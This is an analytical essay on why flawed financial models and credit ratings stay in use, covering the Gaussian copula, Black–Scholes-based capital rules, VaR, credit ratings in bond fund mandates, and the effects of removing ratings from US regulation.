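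The Gaussian copula worked less well as a common language than Black–Scholes did for options. Black–Scholes is an explicit formula, so two computers given the same volatility produce the same price. The usual versions of the Gaussian copula need numerical approximations, and each bank programmed them differently. For the same correlation, one bank's system might price a slice at 0.99% a year and another's at 1.01%. On $100m, that difference is $20,000 a year, which is enough to stall a deal.

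In 2004 JP Morgan tried to get other firms to quote prices using Vasicek's simple formula by giving them a spreadsheet of it. The formula caught on fairly well in Europe, but in the United States rival banks told the market that JP Morgan's model was inaccurate. By 2006 dealers in the standard slices were giving up quoting correlations, and the practice survived mainly in complicated deals that the two sides negotiated directly.

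Comparison value is a weaker explanation here because the Gaussian copula remained the standard model even in the market where traders had stopped using it to quote prices. Something else must have kept it there.

### First-day profit

Most of these deals lasted five to ten years, and traders wanted their bank to record the whole expected profit on the day they made the deal. If a bank sells a ten-year deal for $100m that its model values at $95m, it can record $5m at once or $0.5m a year for ten years. A trader whose bonus depends on this year's profit, and who will probably leave within five years, strongly prefers to record the $5m at once.

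Accountants became stricter about profits that depended on valuation models after the energy company Enron, which had recorded such profits freely, went bankrupt in 2001. They wanted the inputs to a valuation to be observable in a market. Nobody could observe the correlation between two companies' defaults, and banks had been using the correlation between the companies' share prices instead. Interviewees said this was a major reason dealers created a market in standard slices in 2003 and 2004. A trader could then take the market price of a standard slice, run the Gaussian copula backwards and get a correlation that auditors would accept as observed, partly because the model was the market standard.

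Accountants also had to believe that the deal was hedged, meaning that offsetting trades would keep later price moves from wiping out the profit. Traders needed a model to calculate the size of those trades, and risk controllers nearly always checked them with the Gaussian copula. If a trader had used another model, the controllers could decide that the position was too risky and might not allow the deal.

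One quant imagined inventing a much better model. Market prices would still come from the old one, so hedges based on the better model would not match daily price changes and could lose money for years. The inventor would be "vindicated only when long gone from the bank", as MacKenzie and Spears put it. The quant also said that a model's most important role was to record profit, and that without it the traders would leave for competitors.

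Banks could also check whether their valuations matched those of other banks. Every month a service called Totem sent trading desks a list of imaginary deals to price, then returned the other desks' prices without names. A desk whose price was too far from the average received nothing. Accountants and risk controllers used the results to judge whether their own traders' valuations were in line with the market, and the easiest way to be in line was to use the same model as the other desks.

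JP Morgan's behavior supports these accounts. Its quants had developed "base correlation", the version of the Gaussian copula that became the market standard. But according to an interviewee, the bank adopted it for its own valuations only about a year later, because everyone else had.

To earn their bonuses, the traders needed a model that accountants and risk controllers would accept, but it did not have to be the Gaussian copula. If every bank had switched to a better model on the same day, traders could still have recorded first-day profits, unless the new model valued their deals lower. The interviews therefore fit increasing returns and the need to show diligence better than they fit a preference for flattering numbers.

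### The alternative that one bank used

Until about 2005, quants used the Gaussian copula because they had no adequate alternative for valuing these deals. One interviewee remembered modellers using it and "grumbling". Better-founded models appeared in the following years, including Martin Baxter's gamma process model, which came closer to the theory behind Black–Scholes.

MacKenzie and Spears found one bank, a fairly small participant in the market, that used Baxter's model. Its accountants still looked at Gaussian correlations for reference. So a bank could switch alone, though a small dealer perhaps had less to lose from differing from the rest of the market.

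The study does not show that Baxter's model would have predicted losses more accurately. MacKenzie and Spears warn against reading their work as an endorsement of this style of modelling, since hedges based on it have also disrupted markets. The study therefore only partly meets Liebowitz and Margolis's demand for proof that a better product was available. Quants preferred Baxter's model on theoretical grounds, but no test on losses supports that preference.

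### Two crises and a repair

On May 5, 2005, Standard & Poor's cut General Motors and Ford to below investment grade. Several hedge funds had insured the lowest slices of pools of company debt, which a single default can hit, and had bought insurance on middle slices to offset the risk. When they rushed to undo these trades, the prices of the two kinds of slice moved in opposite directions. On some days the models stopped working because no correlation could reproduce the market prices.

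Accounts conflict on whether traders had trusted their models. Within days of the losses, a banker told the *Financial Times* that people had thought the models "almost infallible". When MacKenzie suggested to an interviewee in January 2007 that a model had driven the trades, the interviewee replied that "no-one is that stupid". By then, the interviewee had had more than a year and a half to reconsider.

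The models failed again, and for longer, in the crisis that began in 2007, partly because they assumed that lenders would always recover 40% of what a defaulting company owed. With a fixed 40% recovery, a pool can never lose more than 60%. If the market expects the pool to lose 3% on average, the slice covering losses above 30% can account for at most half of that expected loss, or 1.5% of the pool. When investors feared a general collapse, they demanded more for insuring the safest slices than this limit allowed.

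Quants repaired the Gaussian copula by letting recovery rates fall in a bad economy. If recovery can drop to 10%, the limit in the example rises from 1.5% to 2%. The repair did not work every day, but it was good enough to keep the model dominant. The market had shrunk by then, and traders, accountants and risk controllers already understood the old model, so switching to a very different one was hardly worthwhile.

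The trading desks also survived, which made the model easier to keep. Interviewees described losses of around $1bn, while MacKenzie and Spears estimated that it would take a loss of $20bn to $50bn to bring down a global bank. Losses on that scale came from pools of mortgage securities, on which Citigroup lost $34bn and Merrill Lynch $26bn. The rating agencies graded those pools with simpler models from the same family. In 2001 Standard & Poor's set the correlation between similar mortgage securities at 0.3, the figure it used for companies in the same industry. In an example pool, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 makes the expected loss on the slice that absorbs losses above 12% about four times as large.

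Some bankers deliberately exploited the rating agencies' models. Two interviewees had used software to find the highest-yielding securities that would still earn a pool a large AAA slice, and another's firm sold such software to banks. Higher yields usually mean higher risk, so the software was in effect searching for risks that the rating models missed. People who profit from a model's flaws have a much stronger reason to keep it than people who merely find it a convenient shared language.

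### Option models after the crash of 1987

The Black–Scholes option pricing model went through a market crash and then became part of a regulation. Millo and MacKenzie reconstructed its history partly from interviews held around 2000. In 1975 Fischer Black, who helped develop the model, began selling traders weekly sheets of calculated option prices, which some traders on the Chicago exchange regarded as cheating. By the early 1980s, large firms with traders in several cities were running programs that estimated how much a whole portfolio would gain or lose if the market moved by a given percentage.

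The clearinghouse guarantees trades and collects deposits from traders in case they cannot pay. From 1977 it calculated each deposit by breaking a portfolio of 100 to 200 positions into standard strategies and searching for the combination with the lowest charge. It had to do this for every trader overnight, so its staff sometimes ignored a complicated strategy to save time, and traders complained that they were paying for risks they did not have. A program that simulated market moves was quicker and gave both sides a method they could agree on.

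In the crash of October 1987, a few programs based on Black–Scholes showed an option to buy a share as worth more than the share itself, which makes no sense. Dozens of brokers went bankrupt. Yet in 1994 the SEC provisionally let brokers use the clearinghouse's TIMS simulation to calculate their required capital, and in 1997 it approved this fully.

The SEC tested TIMS against its existing rule for several months in 1990 and 1991. TIMS came closer to the actual gains and losses, but markets were calm at the time. The official who led the test said in a 2001 interview that capital is needed mainly in extreme conditions, and that since TIMS would not provide enough for them, "the model is always wrong!" But the capital rule existed to protect brokers' customers from ordinary losses, and almost everyone in the market already used similar systems.

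*The usefulness of inaccurate models* (Millo and MacKenzie, 2009) uses this history to argue that accuracy mattered less as agreement grew. Its evidence supports a narrower claim. TIMS was more accurate than the rule it replaced, so the SEC did not choose agreement over accuracy when it approved the system. In the early 1990s the clearinghouse built a version that allowed for far more extreme price moves, to set the deposits that protected its own money. As of late 2002 the SEC's capital rule still used the older version. Accuracy seems to have mattered more to the organization that would lose money from a mistake. The clearinghouse could also change its own deposits without the SEC's approval, so the difficulty of rewriting a rule may explain part of the difference.

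According to the *ENCORE Risk Based Haircuts (RBH) and Customer Portfolio Margin (CPM) User Guide* (2024), published by the clearinghouse OCC, brokers may still use TIMS to calculate their capital charges. TIMS prices some options with Black–Scholes and others with a related method. The method has improved since 1987 because it now takes each option's volatility from market prices. For most brokers' positions in large share indexes, the charge is the largest loss across ten market moves between a 10% fall and a 10% rise.

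The SEC official's 2001 remark still describes this method, which does not account for another crash like that of 1987. Suppose a broker has sold one-month options that let their buyers sell $100m of an index at 10% below today's price. If volatility is 20% a year, a 10% fall would cost the broker about $2m, and that loss sets the charge. A fall of 20.5%, as on October 19, 1987, would cost about $10.5m even if volatility did not rise.

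### How bank staff see VaR

Many bank staff defend VaR in private while accepting that the public distrusts it, whereas the quants distrusted a model that they defended to accountants. *Decoupling VaR and regulatory capital* (McCullagh, Cummins and Killian, 2022) draws on confidential interviews with 20 people in Ireland and the UK, including risk managers, traders, treasury managers and regulators, held between January 2018 and January 2019.

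Most of the risk managers said VaR had done what it was supposed to do, and blamed managers who misread the figure or ignored its limits. One said that people expected too much of the figure, which "doesn't tell you how bad that's going to be" on the worst days. An interviewee at a regulator thought it "completely ludicrous" to blame Basel II, the Basel Committee's 2004 rules, because most European banks did not get approval under them until 2008 or 2009. But the 1996 amendment had allowed banks to base trading capital on VaR long before the crisis.

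McCullagh and colleagues also argue that VaR and capital are less directly linked than critics tend to assume. They cite a 2012 McKinsey survey in which half of the banks reviewed used one model to guide traders and another to set capital requirements, so a low VaR need not lead directly to both too much risk and too little capital. Supervisors can also add to the requirement if they dislike the result. A senior trader described submitting a calculation and having the supervisor reply with an "add-on", so that the exercise became one of guessing what the supervisor expected.

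If the interviewees are right, VaR had less influence than its critics believed, and replacing it with expected shortfall will change less than reformers hope. Several said that banks would use the same system to calculate both. But a separate internal VaR can still affect how much risk a bank takes. In 2012 JPMorgan changed the model behind its traders' limit, which gave them room to take more risk. The interviewees were also describing supervision a decade after the crisis, so their accounts are weak evidence of how far supervisors corrected low figures before the crisis.

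Of the 14 interviewees who worked at banks, eight were at banks that used the regulators' standard formula and six were at banks allowed to set capital with their own models. Most of the bank staff were therefore discussing a link between VaR and capital that did not exist where they worked, though some may have known it from earlier jobs. All the bank staff also had a professional interest in the reputation of risk models. The article quotes individuals without counting how many held each view, and the interviewees did not all agree. A former trader working for an advocacy body said that in a crisis, "every single assumption underlying VaR goes out the window."

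The interviews are more convincing about daily work, which the speakers knew firsthand. Risk managers found VaR easy to explain and calculate, and none of the reasons they gave for using it depended on regulation. One, at a bank with its own approved model, expected banks to keep managing their trading with VaR and to calculate capital separately under the new rules, because the new calculations are too complicated for managing positions. A regulator expected the same, explaining that the new rules will require banks to produce the trading and capital figures from the same underlying system, but not with the same risk measure.

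## Fund contracts: how the use of credit ratings grew after 2008

Bond funds describe their use of credit ratings in documents they have to publish, so researchers can count references to ratings across a whole market. Baghai, Becker and Pitschner (2024) did this for the United States and Europe in *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets*. They found that references to ratings became more common during the 2010s, even though ratings had failed badly in the financial crisis and no rule required these funds to use them.

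### What an investment mandate does

A fund's investment mandate is the part of its agreement with investors that says what the manager may buy. Investors want limits because they bear most of the losses. Suppose a $100m fund holds bonds rated BBB−, the lowest investment grade, which yield 5%, while bonds rated BB+, one grade lower, yield 7%. By moving $30m into the BB+ bonds, the manager raises the fund's yield to 5.6%. In a good year the fund outperforms its rivals and attracts new money, which earns the manager more fees, but if the bonds default, the investors lose money. A mandate that bars bonds below investment grade prevents the manager from taking this risk. The strictest mandates also force the manager to sell a bond when an agency cuts its rating from BBB− to BB+.

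Ratings suit this purpose because an outside firm produces them and anyone can look them up. ECGI's *The Private Use of Credit Ratings* quotes the asset manager BlackRock as saying that ratings in investment guidelines help communicate clearly how a client's money should be managed. Breaking a mandate can be expensive. Investors sued Schwab for departing from the stated policies of its YieldPlus fund, and Schwab paid $119m to settle.

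Fund mandates vary in strictness. Baghai and colleagues reprint several in a 2022 draft of their study. Northwestern Mutual's Select Bond Portfolio put at least 80% of its assets in investment-grade bonds and allowed up to 10% in lower grades. The manager decided whether unrated bonds were of comparable quality. Prudential's Total Return Bond Fund could put up to half of its money below investment grade, but nothing below CCC. A Vanguard fund for New Jersey municipal bonds promised "high-quality" bonds and mentioned no ratings.

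### Counting references to ratings

The US sample consists of 19,304 summary prospectuses that 2,642 bond funds filed between 2010 and 2020. Each is two or three pages long and must include a section on investment strategy. The sample excludes funds that hold only US government debt. It also excludes money market funds, which lend for short periods, because a rule based on ratings restricted them until 2016. The European sample has 12,382 similar documents, dated 2012 to 2021, from 2,189 funds based in Luxembourg.

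A program classified each mandate as follows:

1. It extracted the strategy section and kept only statements about credit quality.
2. It discarded examples, along with phrases that resemble ratings, such as "S&P 500" and "Class A".
3. It searched for direct references, meaning an agency's name, a letter grade or a general term such as "rating agency".
4. It searched for indirect references, such as "investment grade", "high yield" and "junk". (The last two both mean below investment grade.)

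The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen US documents by hand, and the program had classified 97 of them without any error.

| Share of funds whose mandate contains | US, 2010 | US, 2020 | Europe, 2012 | Europe, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct reference | 56.5% | 62.2% | 22.5% | 30.0% |
| An indirect reference | 83.6% | 89.7% | 35.5% | 57.4% |
| Either kind | 90.0% | 94.4% | 46.8% | 65.0% |
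| Neither | 10.0% | 5.6% | 53.2% | 35.0% |

In the United States, the share of funds that did not mention ratings fell by 44%, or almost half. The article's abstract reports the same fall for Europe, but the figures in the article show a fall of about a third there.

Funds rarely dropped ratings. Fewer than 0.5% of the US funds that mentioned ratings in one year had stopped by the next, while about 8.5% of the others had started. In total, funds added ratings about 100 times and removed them about 40 times. These changes account for about half of the US increase. The rest comes from funds entering and leaving the sample, and is less certain because the number of funds filing these summaries doubled over the decade while the number of bond funds grew by less than a fifth.

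In a longer series, based on prospectuses for whole groups of funds, the share of groups mentioning ratings was 97% in 2007 and 98% in 2009. Between 2009 and 2010, references to S&P fell from 72% to 69% and references to Moody's from 70% to 68%, but both had recovered by 2018. References to Fitch rose throughout. If the crisis damaged the agencies' reputation with fund companies, the damage was small and temporary.

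### Why earlier versions found a smaller rise

The first published figures showed smaller increases. An early summary on ProMarket reported that direct references rose from 46% to 48% between 2010 and 2017, and indirect ones from 75% to 78%. It described the use of ratings as "high and stable". For the same years, *The Private Use of Credit Ratings* (Baghai, Becker and Pitschner, 2019) reported that direct references rose from 56% to 60% and indirect ones from 84% to 90%. The published article does not explain why the levels rose by about ten points between versions. A longer list of search terms or a different sample could account for the difference.

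Both of these versions counted direct and indirect references separately. A fund that mentions both "BBB−" and "investment grade" appears in both totals, so the totals don't show how many funds make no reference to ratings. In an October 2019 revision, Baghai and colleagues combined the two kinds of reference and found that the share of funds with neither fell from one in ten in 2010 to one in seventeen in 2018. Later versions extended the US data to 2020 and added Europe.

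The headline also sounds larger because it describes the change in a small remainder, which fell from 10.0% to 5.6%. The corresponding rise from 90.0% to 94.4% is 4.4 percentage points, less than the six-point rise in indirect references in the 2019 draft. It is still a rise, contrary to the expectation that the crisis would drive funds away from ratings.

### What regulation cannot explain

After the crisis, Congress told US agencies to remove ratings from their rules. Nine in ten funds outside those rules used ratings, and the share went up, so rules were not the only source of demand for ratings.

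Money market funds provide a contrast, because the SEC did have a ratings rule for them. The share whose summaries mentioned ratings fell from 29% in 2015 to 6% in 2020, after the SEC's change to the rule took effect, so the text search can detect a decline in the use of ratings. But a fund that mentions no ratings may still use them, since the old rule covered all money market funds and most of their summaries did not mention ratings.

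Regulation could still have an indirect effect. According to an article in the Review of Finance, regulation discourages insurance companies from holding low-rated bonds. When a bond loses its investment grade, it loses some potential buyers, and its price is likely to fall. A fund that no ratings rule covers therefore has a reason to watch the rating, even if its manager thinks the agency is wrong.

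### Accuracy by type of bond

Baghai and colleagues suggested in 2019 that funds kept using ratings because they had no practical alternative, they thought well of ratings, or the industry's contracts were inefficient. The second explanation depends on which ratings failed. Ratings of mortgage securities significantly understated the risk of default before July 2007, according to *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2016). However, most bond funds mainly hold the debt of companies, cities and states.

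*Credit ratings across asset classes* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund, 2017) tested whether the same grade means the same thing for different kinds of bond, and found large and persistent differences. The figures below come from a 2011 version of the study, which covered Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. The default figures were reported in Fortune's *Report accuses Moody's of ratings bias* (2011), and the downgrade figures in Rice University's *All credit ratings are not created equal* (2011). Structured bonds include mortgage securities.

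| Type of bond, all rated A | Share that defaulted | Share with a lower rating after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | 0% | 3.3% |
| Municipal | 0.49% | 6.1% |
| Corporate | 1.83% | 27.4% |
| Financial | 4.92% | 17.8% |
| Structured | 27.2% | 33.3% |

An A-rated structured bond was about fifteen times as likely to default as an A-rated corporate bond, and more than fifty times as likely as an A-rated municipal bond. Corporate bonds lost their A grade nearly as often as structured bonds did, but few of them defaulted. A downgrade well before any default is useful to a fund that requires a minimum rating, because it leaves time to sell.

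Cornaggia and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the underlying risks and partly to the agencies' incentives. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* compares their default data with Moody's revenue. Structured products earned Moody's the most revenue and defaulted the most, while public finance bonds were lowest on both.

So most of these funds were using ratings that the crisis had not discredited. Specialist mortgage funds supplied only 165 of the 19,304 US filings. The growth of ratings in mandates is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that discredited measures become entrenched, because ratings failed for mortgage securities and stayed in use mainly where they had worked.

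However, the use of ratings doesn't perfectly match their accuracy. Corporate bond funds mention ratings most often, about five percentage points more than municipal funds. Baghai and colleagues, citing Cornaggia and colleagues, attribute this to ratings having been most reliable for corporate bonds. But according to slides from a Penn State forum, published by XBRL US (2019), municipal ratings have historically been more accurate than corporate ratings. If that is right, something besides accuracy affects which funds use ratings.

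If a mixed fund's mandate sets one minimum grade for every kind of bond, its manager can also take more risk within that limit by buying the kind with the most generous ratings. Northwestern Mutual's fund bought corporate bonds and mortgage securities under the same limit. Some funds have separate rules, but the rule for mortgage securities can be the looser one. In 2016 the Harbor Bond Fund required at least a B rating for its other low-grade bonds but allowed mortgage securities of any quality.

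### No alternative, or habit?

A good opinion of ratings explains why funds kept them, but not why more funds adopted them. The published article adds competition to the explanations listed in the earlier drafts. If investors prefer managers who accept limits, each fund has to offer limits to attract money. The evidence from investors' behavior is thin. The June 2019 draft found that funds attracted more money after adding ratings to their mandates and less after removing them. In the October revision, only the second effect remained, and it rested on a small number of funds. The published article doesn't include such a test.

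Whether funds lack an alternative to ratings is hard to judge from the mandates alone. The article mentions market prices as another measure of credit risk. A fund could, for example, refuse any bond that yields more than three percentage points above government debt. But yields jump in a panic, and the fund might then have to sell most of its holdings at low prices. Ratings change more slowly, and investors can see them free of charge for many bonds. Index funds can promise to follow an index instead, and they are about 20 percentage points less likely than other funds to mention ratings. However, many bond indexes admit only investment-grade bonds, so these funds often still depend on ratings through the index.

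Funds run by the same company tend to use the same wording, which is some evidence of habit. If all of a company's other funds name one of the three big agencies, a fund is 83 percentage points more likely to name one than if none of them do. For references to credit ratings of any kind, the gap is only 26 points. Lawyers who reuse a standard text would produce this pattern, but so would a company-wide investment policy. Comparing two companies with the same policy but different lawyers would help to separate the two explanations.

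New funds have no old mandate to rewrite, yet 91% of them referred to ratings a year after entering the US sample. This counts against the idea that funds keep ratings only because contracts are troublesome to change. New funds may still use ratings for their comparison value, because they have to explain themselves to investors who already know what "investment grade" means. As in the adoption example, the term becomes more useful as more funds use it. Use in Europe was lower and grew faster, which fits this account, but it would also fit if European funds valued ratings more as more European companies acquired them.

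### Whether a written limit changes what managers buy

The 94% figure counts mandates that mention ratings, even if they don't restrict what the fund buys. A fund that says it may buy high-yield bonds is included even if it sets no limit on them. The researchers also identified funds that commit to holding mainly investment-grade or mainly high-yield bonds, either by setting a minimum of at least 70% of assets or by using words such as "primarily". These funds made up only about a fifth of the observations in their data on purchases. Many other funds set looser limits, like Prudential's, but the 94% figure doesn't separate them from funds with no limit.

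Funds that make a clear commitment on ratings have holdings that match it. Among funds that hold corporate bonds, those with an investment-grade mandate had 96% of these bonds in investment grade, compared with 7% for high-yield funds and 60% for funds that mentioned no ratings. Schwab's settlement suggests one reason for managers to comply.

Holdings that match a fund's rating limit do not prove that the limit caused them. A manager who prefers safe bonds will probably write a safe mandate and attract cautious investors, and would have bought much the same bonds without the limit. Downgrades are a better test because the mandate was in place before the bond's rating fell. Funds committed to neither investment-grade nor high-yield bonds were 51 percentage points more likely to sell a bond in the quarter when it fell below investment grade. Investment-grade funds were about 61 points more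 likely to sell, and high-yield funds about 16. The written limit may therefore add about ten points to a reaction that most funds share.

Even that estimate is flawed because the researchers counted a bond that lost its rating altogether as a downgrade. A repaid bond loses its rating and leaves the fund, so part of the 51 points may not reflect decisions to sell. Managers of investment-grade funds may also dislike low-rated bonds more than other managers do, regardless of their mandates. To isolate the effect of the mandate's wording, researchers would need funds whose mandates changed for reasons unrelated to the manager's plans.

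According to BIS's *Investment mandates and fire sales* (2019), about a third of US corporate bond issuers and nearly half of European ones were rated BBB in 2018, the lowest investment-grade rating. If a recession led to many of them being downgraded together, funds with the same limit would sell the same bonds at the same time, much as banks did when rising volatility pushed them over their VaR limits.

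## Changes in the rules: what happened when ratings were taken out of regulation

Most US bond funds mention credit ratings in their mandates, though no rule requires it. Banks, brokers and insurers had less choice, because for decades their regulators based capital requirements and investment limits on ratings. After the financial crisis, US authorities removed ratings from many of these rules. If the rules had created the demand for ratings, that demand should then have fallen.

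### The regulatory license argument

From the mid-1970s the rating agencies grew richer while failing to foresee a series of large defaults, including Orange County, California's. The law professor Frank Partnoy blames regulation in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999). He argues that when a rule gives better treatment to highly rated bonds, the agencies are in effect selling that treatment, which he calls a "regulatory license". Borrowers will pay for it even if investors learn nothing from the rating.

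Under the Basel Committee's 2004 rules, raising the rating of $100m of bonds by one notch, from A+ to AA−, cut the capital requirement of a bank holding them by $2.4m. That saved the bank $144,000 a year if capital cost it six percentage points more than borrowed money. Banks competing for the bonds would pass some of the saving on by accepting a lower interest rate, so the borrower had a reason to pay for the higher rating whether or not its bonds were any safer.

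John Moody published the first ratings, of railroad bonds, in 1909, and for two decades they had no official role. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let banks value bonds rated BBB or better at cost but made them write lower-rated bonds down toward market prices. From 1936 banks could no longer buy bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. The next big step came in 1975, when the SEC began using ratings to set brokers' capital requirements. It accepted ratings only from agencies it had designated as "nationally recognized", and other regulators adopted the same list.

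*What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) describes rating as a small and fairly unprofitable business before regulators relied on it. The timing alone is weak evidence that regulation made the business grow, because the bond market also grew enormously after 1975. Ratings also had some value as forecasts. Partnoy's 1999 article cites research in which 10% of bonds with Moody's top grade defaulted between 1900 and 1943, compared with more than 40% of bonds rated Ba, just below investment grade. He responds that agencies keep their record respectable by correcting ratings after bad news is public.

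Two rule changes that left the bonds themselves unchanged provide better evidence. *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (Soroushian 2016) reviews both. In 2003 the SEC added DBRS to its list of recognized rating agencies. Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan found that bonds then rose in value if DBRS had rated them higher than its competitors had and the higher rating eased a regulatory requirement. In 2002 regulators cut the capital that banks needed for highly rated securities backed by commercial mortgages. Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace found that the prices of these securities rose relative to similar corporate bonds, while lower-rated ones showed no such reaction. The agencies then upgraded commercial mortgage securities much faster than comparable residential ones, whose rules had not changed. So investors do pay for the regulatory benefits of a high rating, and the agencies seem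 to have given more high ratings when those benefits became more valuable.

Some investors could buy only highly rated mortgage securities. In July 2007 the rating agencies began downgrading these securities in large numbers. According to NAIC (2024), an account by US insurance regulators, the agencies cut nearly 70% of the residential mortgage securities that had started at AAA to below investment grade, and often raised their loss estimates to 20 times the original figure. Some companies, such as the insurer AIG, had also sold the benefit of their own high ratings. By the end of 2007 AIG had sold $379bn of credit protection to financial institutions that wanted to reduce their capital requirements rather than their risk.

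### Section 939A and the substitutes for ratings

Partnoy had recommended deleting ratings from the rules, and Congress ordered this in July 2010. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their regulations with another standard of creditworthiness. The agencies did so one rule at a time.

| Rule | What replaced ratings | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
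| Which bonds national banks may buy | The bank's own finding that the risk of default is low and that it can expect full and timely repayment | June 2012 |
| Which bonds credit unions may buy | A similar finding, which has to hold even in bad economic conditions | December 2012 |
| Banks' capital requirements | One risk weight for all corporate bonds, a formula for slices of loan pools, and an international classification of countries for government debt | October 2013 |
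| What money market funds may buy | A finding by the fund's board that the credit risk is minimal | September 2015 |
| Regulation M, which restricts trading by firms that are selling new securities | Credit risk models | June 2023 |

The change to Regulation M was the SEC's final step under section 939A, according to SEC (2023), almost thirteen years after the Act.

None of the substitutes does everything a rating did. Under the first two rules in the table, a bank or credit union judges its own bonds, and it has a strong incentive to judge them favorably. Ratings no longer have an automatic effect, but the institution may still consult them if it can justify doing so, and it can cite them to defend a purchase.

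Written definitions also sort bonds less finely than letter grades. The 2004 Basel rules had four classes for corporate bonds, and the US version of the later rules has one. An American bank therefore needs $8m of capital for $100m of corporate bonds whether they are rated AAA or BBB, so the rule gives it no reason to choose the safer ones. An official at a US bank regulator told Congress in 2011 that it was hard to write definitions precise enough to replace the Basel classes.

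The formula for loan pools is more sensitive to risk, but it reacts late. If each loan in a pool would need capital of 8%, the formula takes 8% of the loans whose borrowers are paying and 50% of those that are seriously overdue, and divides the total among the slices, with the most going to the lowest. If no loans are seriously overdue, a $100m slice that absorbs losses above 12% of the pool needs about $1.7m of capital. If 10% are, it needs about $7.2m. Soroushian objects that the requirement rises only after borrowers have missed payments, so a pool of bad loans looks safe until then.

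Other countries did not follow the United States. The Basel Committee proposed removing ratings from its bank capital standard, and banks objected. In October 2015, Inside Mortgage Finance's *Basel Likely to Allow for Use of Credit Ratings to Gauge Risk* reported that the Committee was preparing an "about face". The revised standard kept ratings. The EU planned to remove all references to ratings from its financial rules by 2020, but its bank capital rules still use them.

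Congress also tried to make the agencies legally liable for the ratings that borrowers print in a prospectus, the document that describes a new security to investors. *A hard nut to crack*, by Mennillo and Sinclair, describes how the agencies escaped this liability by refusing to let borrowers print their ratings. An SEC rule required sellers of asset-backed securities to disclose ratings, so the sellers could no longer comply. In November 2010 the SEC promised not to act against sellers who left the ratings out. The refusal worked because a rule still required ratings, as Partnoy's argument would predict.

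### One kind of bond, without ratings

State governments regulate US insurers, so section 939A does not bind insurance regulators. Their coordinating body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), had already dropped ratings for mortgage securities in 2009 and 2010 but kept them for corporate, municipal and other bonds. This created a natural experiment, because insurers' choices of other bonds show what they would probably have done with mortgage securities without the change.

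Under the old rule, the NAIC converted every rating into one of six classes. For a life insurer, the capital requirement was 0.4% of a bond's value for ratings of A− and above, 1.3% for the BBB grades, 4.6% for BB, 10% for B, 23% for CCC and 30% for anything lower. Regulators can intervene if an insurer's capital falls below twice its total requirement. When the agencies downgraded mortgage securities in 2009, life insurers' requirement for them was about to rise from about $2bn to more than $14bn.

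The NAIC hired two large bond investors, PIMCO for residential mortgage securities and BlackRock for commercial ones, to estimate losses instead. The new calculation has three steps:

1. The firm estimates how much of its principal a security will lose in each of several scenarios for the economy and property prices, and averages the results by probability.
2. It subtracts this expected loss from the face value to get an "intrinsic value".
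3. The insurer's capital requirement is roughly the amount by which its book value, the value at which it carries the security in its accounts, exceeds the intrinsic value. The NAIC then fits the result into the old six classes, so the minimum is 0.4% for a life insurer.

If a security has a face value of $100 and an expected loss of $12, its intrinsic value is $88. An insurer that carries it at $90 needs about $2 of capital, while one that has written it down to $88 needs only the minimum, about 35 cents.

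But capital exists to absorb losses that are worse than expected. Suppose one bond pays $50 whatever happens, while another pays $100 in a good economy and nothing in a bad one, with even odds. Both have an expected loss of $50, and an insurer may carry both at $50. The first bond is riskless and the second could become worthless, but the new rule requires only 20 cents of capital for each. The old rule did not distinguish between them either, but it would probably have put both in the lowest class and required $15 for each, which at least provided a cushion for the risky one.

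### What insurers did with the new rule

Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, calculate that by 2012 insurers needed $3.73bn of capital for mortgage securities, compared with $19.36bn if the ratings rule had stayed. MetLife and the teachers' pension provider TIAA saved $3bn between them.

Insurers' purchases changed almost at once. The investment-grade share of the new commercial mortgage securities they bought fell from 92.5% in the two years before the new rule to 47.0% in the two years after. Over the same periods, the investment-grade share of their corporate bond purchases fell from 91.3% to 89.1%. If mortgage securities would otherwise have followed corporate bonds, the new rule accounts for a drop of about 43 percentage points. A larger supply of low-grade mortgage securities could explain some of this, but Becker and Opp also found that insurers bought a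 larger share of each risky new issue than before, replacing other investors. Insurers with less spare capital shifted most toward risky securities.

*Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2020) followed insurers until 2015 and found that their low-rated mortgage holdings came more from keeping old securities than from buying new ones. Insurers normally sell bonds after a downgrade, because the capital requirement goes up. They went on selling downgraded corporate bonds but kept their downgraded mortgage securities. The share of their mortgage securities rated below investment grade rose from 22% in 2009 to 34% in 2015, while the share for their other bonds stayed at about 5%. By 2015 mortgage securities made up 40% of their holdings below investment grade. New purchases added only modestly to the total, because few new mortgage securities came to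 market.

To test whether capital requirements caused this, Becker and colleagues compared securities just above and just below the boundaries between the six classes. These securities are almost identical, except that insurers must hold more capital against those on one side. Life insurers were between 1.2 and 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell the securities that required more capital. This is strong evidence, because it is hard to think of another reason for sales to jump exactly at the boundaries.

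### Whether the change helped

The researchers agree on what insurers did but judge it differently. Becker and Opp warn that the new rule "may sow the seeds for future solvency problems". Hanley and Nikolova (2021), in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, give more weight to the benefits. If insurers had needed to find billions of dollars of capital in 2009, they would probably have sold mortgage securities into a collapsed market. After the change, they were less likely to sell distressed mortgage securities, to sell corporate bonds just to book a profit, or to need outside capital. Ellul's summary of the study, *Paper Spotlight*, reports that the change saved insurers $17.6bn of capital and that insurers with larger savings made fewer of these sales. The drawback was that insurers also bought more low-rated mortgage securities, and the insurers whose portfolios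 had done worst in the crisis were the most likely to buy them.

Becker and colleagues accept that the relief may have prevented a fire sale, but object that this did not require relief without an end date or relief for securities that insurers had not yet bought. The objection is hard to answer, because a temporary exemption for securities that insurers already owned would have achieved the same benefit, and Hanley and Nikolova's findings on avoided sales concern only those securities. Mortgage securities recovered strongly after the crisis, so holding them was profitable, though Becker and Opp point out that this could have been luck.

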